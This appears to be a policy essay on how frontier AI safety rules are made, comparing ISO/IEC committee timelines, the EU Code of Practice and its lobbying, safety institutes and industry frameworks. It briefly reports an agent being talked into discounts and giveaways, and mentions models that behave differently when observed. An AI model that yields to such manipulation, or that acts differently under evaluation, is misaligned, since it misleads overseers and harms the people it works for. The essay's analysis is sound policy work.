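ISO (2026) still puts new proposals on a 36-month track. If a committee had started a standard on testing chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the standard might not have been finished until November 2025. By then, developers had released models that reason at length before answering and agents that use a computer. A company that released a major model every four months would release nine during one such project.

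A test of an AI model can become outdated within months. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic published this in June 2025. By December, newer models and better oversight tools had substantially improved the results in its own offices, while a standards project proposed in June would have barely begun drafting. But when the improved system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. A standard for testing whether users can manipulate an agent might therefore stay useful for longer than one built around a particular task.

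ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 takes a long time even to describe what AI can do. In October 2024 it postponed publication of its classification of AI methods and capabilities by nine months, to April 2027, and the United Kingdom objected.

### The Code of Practice

In Europe, the most detailed rules for these models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took about ten months. Signing is voluntary. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework, test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

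The Code therefore covers much of what the committees have left out, although each company still sets its own acceptable level of risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little in the AI Act addresses malicious use of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

The Code also needs the sort of detail a standards committee would normally supply. One of its commitments requires companies to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to explain how to interpret this commitment, and provides a checklist. If the checklist had been part of a standard, national bodies would have voted on it.

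Industry had close access to the drafting of the Code, even though it took place outside a standards committee. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl published before the final text, found that the Commission's AI Office had admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process. Model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions through an app and could not unmute themselves.

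Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. That was true by headcount, but the workshops gave developers much better access to the people writing the text.

Leaked lobbying papers also show that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The chairs made that change in the third draft. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated. The papers don't prove that the chairs acted because of the request, but they are more direct evidence of lobbying than anything public about JTC 21.

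Companies could also threaten not to sign the Code, which would have been largely pointless without their signatures. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" without the developers. Meta refused to sign the final version. A large developer could put pressure on the Code's chairs by itself, whereas in a standards ballot it would have to persuade national bodies to vote against a text it disliked.

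### What the 2026 amendment asks for

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies may use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but only until a harmonised standard is available. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

The original Article 40(2) of the AI Act already let the Commission request standards for general-purpose models too, "as applicable". It also required the Commission to ask for work on using less energy to develop these models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

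Lawmakers added a paragraph to Article 40(2) in July 2026, through Regulation 2026/1744. It obliges the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for high-risk systems in products that have their own safety laws. The text published by the Council of the EU says these standards should help companies comply with the AI Act and the product law together. The maker of a medical device with built-in AI could avoid repeating tests and paperwork. The new paragraph doesn't mention general-purpose models.

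The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission still assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code before starting on standards. This might leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. If the Commission requested standards in early 2027 and they took four years, its target for the average European standard, they would come out in 2031.

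### Government institutes and industry groups

Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). These institutes test models and try to improve the tests. The British institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. One reason is that slightly rewording a question can substantially change the result.

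Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti about tests of biology knowledge. If a model can't answer difficult biology questions, it probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon. But a model that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions. A committee could therefore use such a test to decide which models need closer study, but a high score alone wouldn't justify banning one.

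In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum drew on its member companies' expertise to comment on NIST's outline for an AI testing standard (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023.

Companies also write rules for themselves. By April 2025, 12 major developers had published safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Typically, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. It can revise the framework at any time without outside approval.

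The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, says the Forum's members are working on standardised ways to assess capabilities. It also says that deciding which risks are acceptable for which benefits requires inclusive public discussion, so even this industry group doesn't present the level of safety as a purely technical question.

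The Forum now backs a formal standard as well. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to join a project at INCITS, which also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42. The project, INCITS 594202x, will produce a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological threats. It is a national project, so only INCITS members decide on the text for now.

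### Choosing the forum

A company or government that expects to lose in one body can take its text to another. For example, Chinese companies took their camera standards to the UN telecoms body, and Microsoft took its document format to Ecma before the format went to JTC 1. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls making use of differences between countries' rules "regulatory venue shopping". The paper cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, so there is plenty of choice.

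The report recommends more overlap between different bodies' rules, which would also lower costs for multinational companies. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and its advisers included two Microsoft employees and an ANSI vice-president. These ties don't make the recommendation wrong, but the value of overlap depends on the quality of the shared rules.

A company that ultimately wants an ISO standard might still start in an industry group. Suppose an ISO standard based on its text would be worth 10 to the company, and an industry standard 3. If SC 42 has a 20% chance of accepting the text and an industry group has a 90% chance, the SC 42 route is worth 2 on average and the industry route 2.7. If there is also a 50% chance that ISO later adopts the industry standard unchanged, the value of the industry route rises to 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3), or about 5.9.

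JTC 1 long had two routes for adopting standards written elsewhere. In the fast track, a P-member or certain partner organisations, such as Ecma, submitted an existing standard for an enquiry ballot. The other route was for "publicly available specifications", a name ISO also uses for documents its own committees write, such as ISO/PAS 8800. JTC 1 first recognised an outside organisation as a submitter, which could then send in finished specifications for a ballot. In both cases, national bodies could comment and vote no, but they had no say in the earlier drafts. In October 2026, an adoption process with the same purpose replaced both routes.

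OpenChain is a good example because, like most AI standards, it is a process standard. It sets out how a company should manage its compliance with open-source software licences. Companies wrote it together in a Linux Foundation project. In 2020 JTC 1 recognised an arm of the foundation as a submitter, and by December ISO and IEC had published the text, functionally unchanged, as ISO/IEC 5230.

The Linux Foundation also hosts the two main protocols for AI agents, so these could follow a similar path. The Commission may open another path in Europe with its October 2026 proposal, which would allow wider use of outside specifications under certain conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

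A standards body can have good reasons to adopt a text written elsewhere. Companies had already tried OpenChain before it reached ISO, and a committee starting from nothing might have written something worse. Adoption is riskier when the people a text affects had no part in the forum that wrote it, because that forum makes the main choices before the ballot.

### Should frontier safety move into ISO and IEC?

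The best reason to move the writing of these rules to the standards committees is that China takes part in them. American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, and China isn't on Scholefield and colleagues' list of countries with safety institutes. But Chinese and American experts both attend SC 42, and the Chinese-led draft on generative AI already mentions models that behave differently when observed. The two countries could use SC 42 to write a common test for such behaviour if they ever want one.

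A company would also find it harder to weaken an ISO standard than its own safety framework, since changing the standard takes a ballot. The standard's weight in trade law would encourage governments to base their own rules on it. But if the standard were loose, that same weight would make stricter national rules harder to defend.

The need to keep some test details secret is a serious difficulty for published standards. If ISO published the questions in a test for knowledge of biological weapons, attackers might learn which information matters. A standard could instead describe only how to run the test, while a government institute serves as the independent body that holds the questions. Regulators can also get access to models that a committee of 250 people would not. A draft regulation described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*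 would let the Commission require a developer to open a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for an evaluation.

The committees may also lack people who know how to test frontier models. Many of these experts work for the developers or the institutes, and three years of meetings would take them away from that work.

Fear of industry capture is a weaker reason to stay out of these committees, because the same companies are influential in the other forums. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about industry's role in both standards and codes. SC 42 at least includes many countries that have no frontier developer to protect, though multinationals can send staff to those countries' delegations too.

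Dividing the work between standards bodies and governments seems better than moving all of it. ISO and IEC could standardise vocabulary, test reports and the format of incident reports, which change slowly and are more useful when every country uses the same ones. Governments and their institutes could keep the secret tests and set the limits, which they can revise faster than ISO and IEC can. ISO and the UN already divide car safety work roughly this way.

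The American project could upset this division. If its members put acceptable risk levels into their framework and ANSI then sends it to JTC 1 for adoption, the other countries would have no formal say on those levels until they voted on the finished text.
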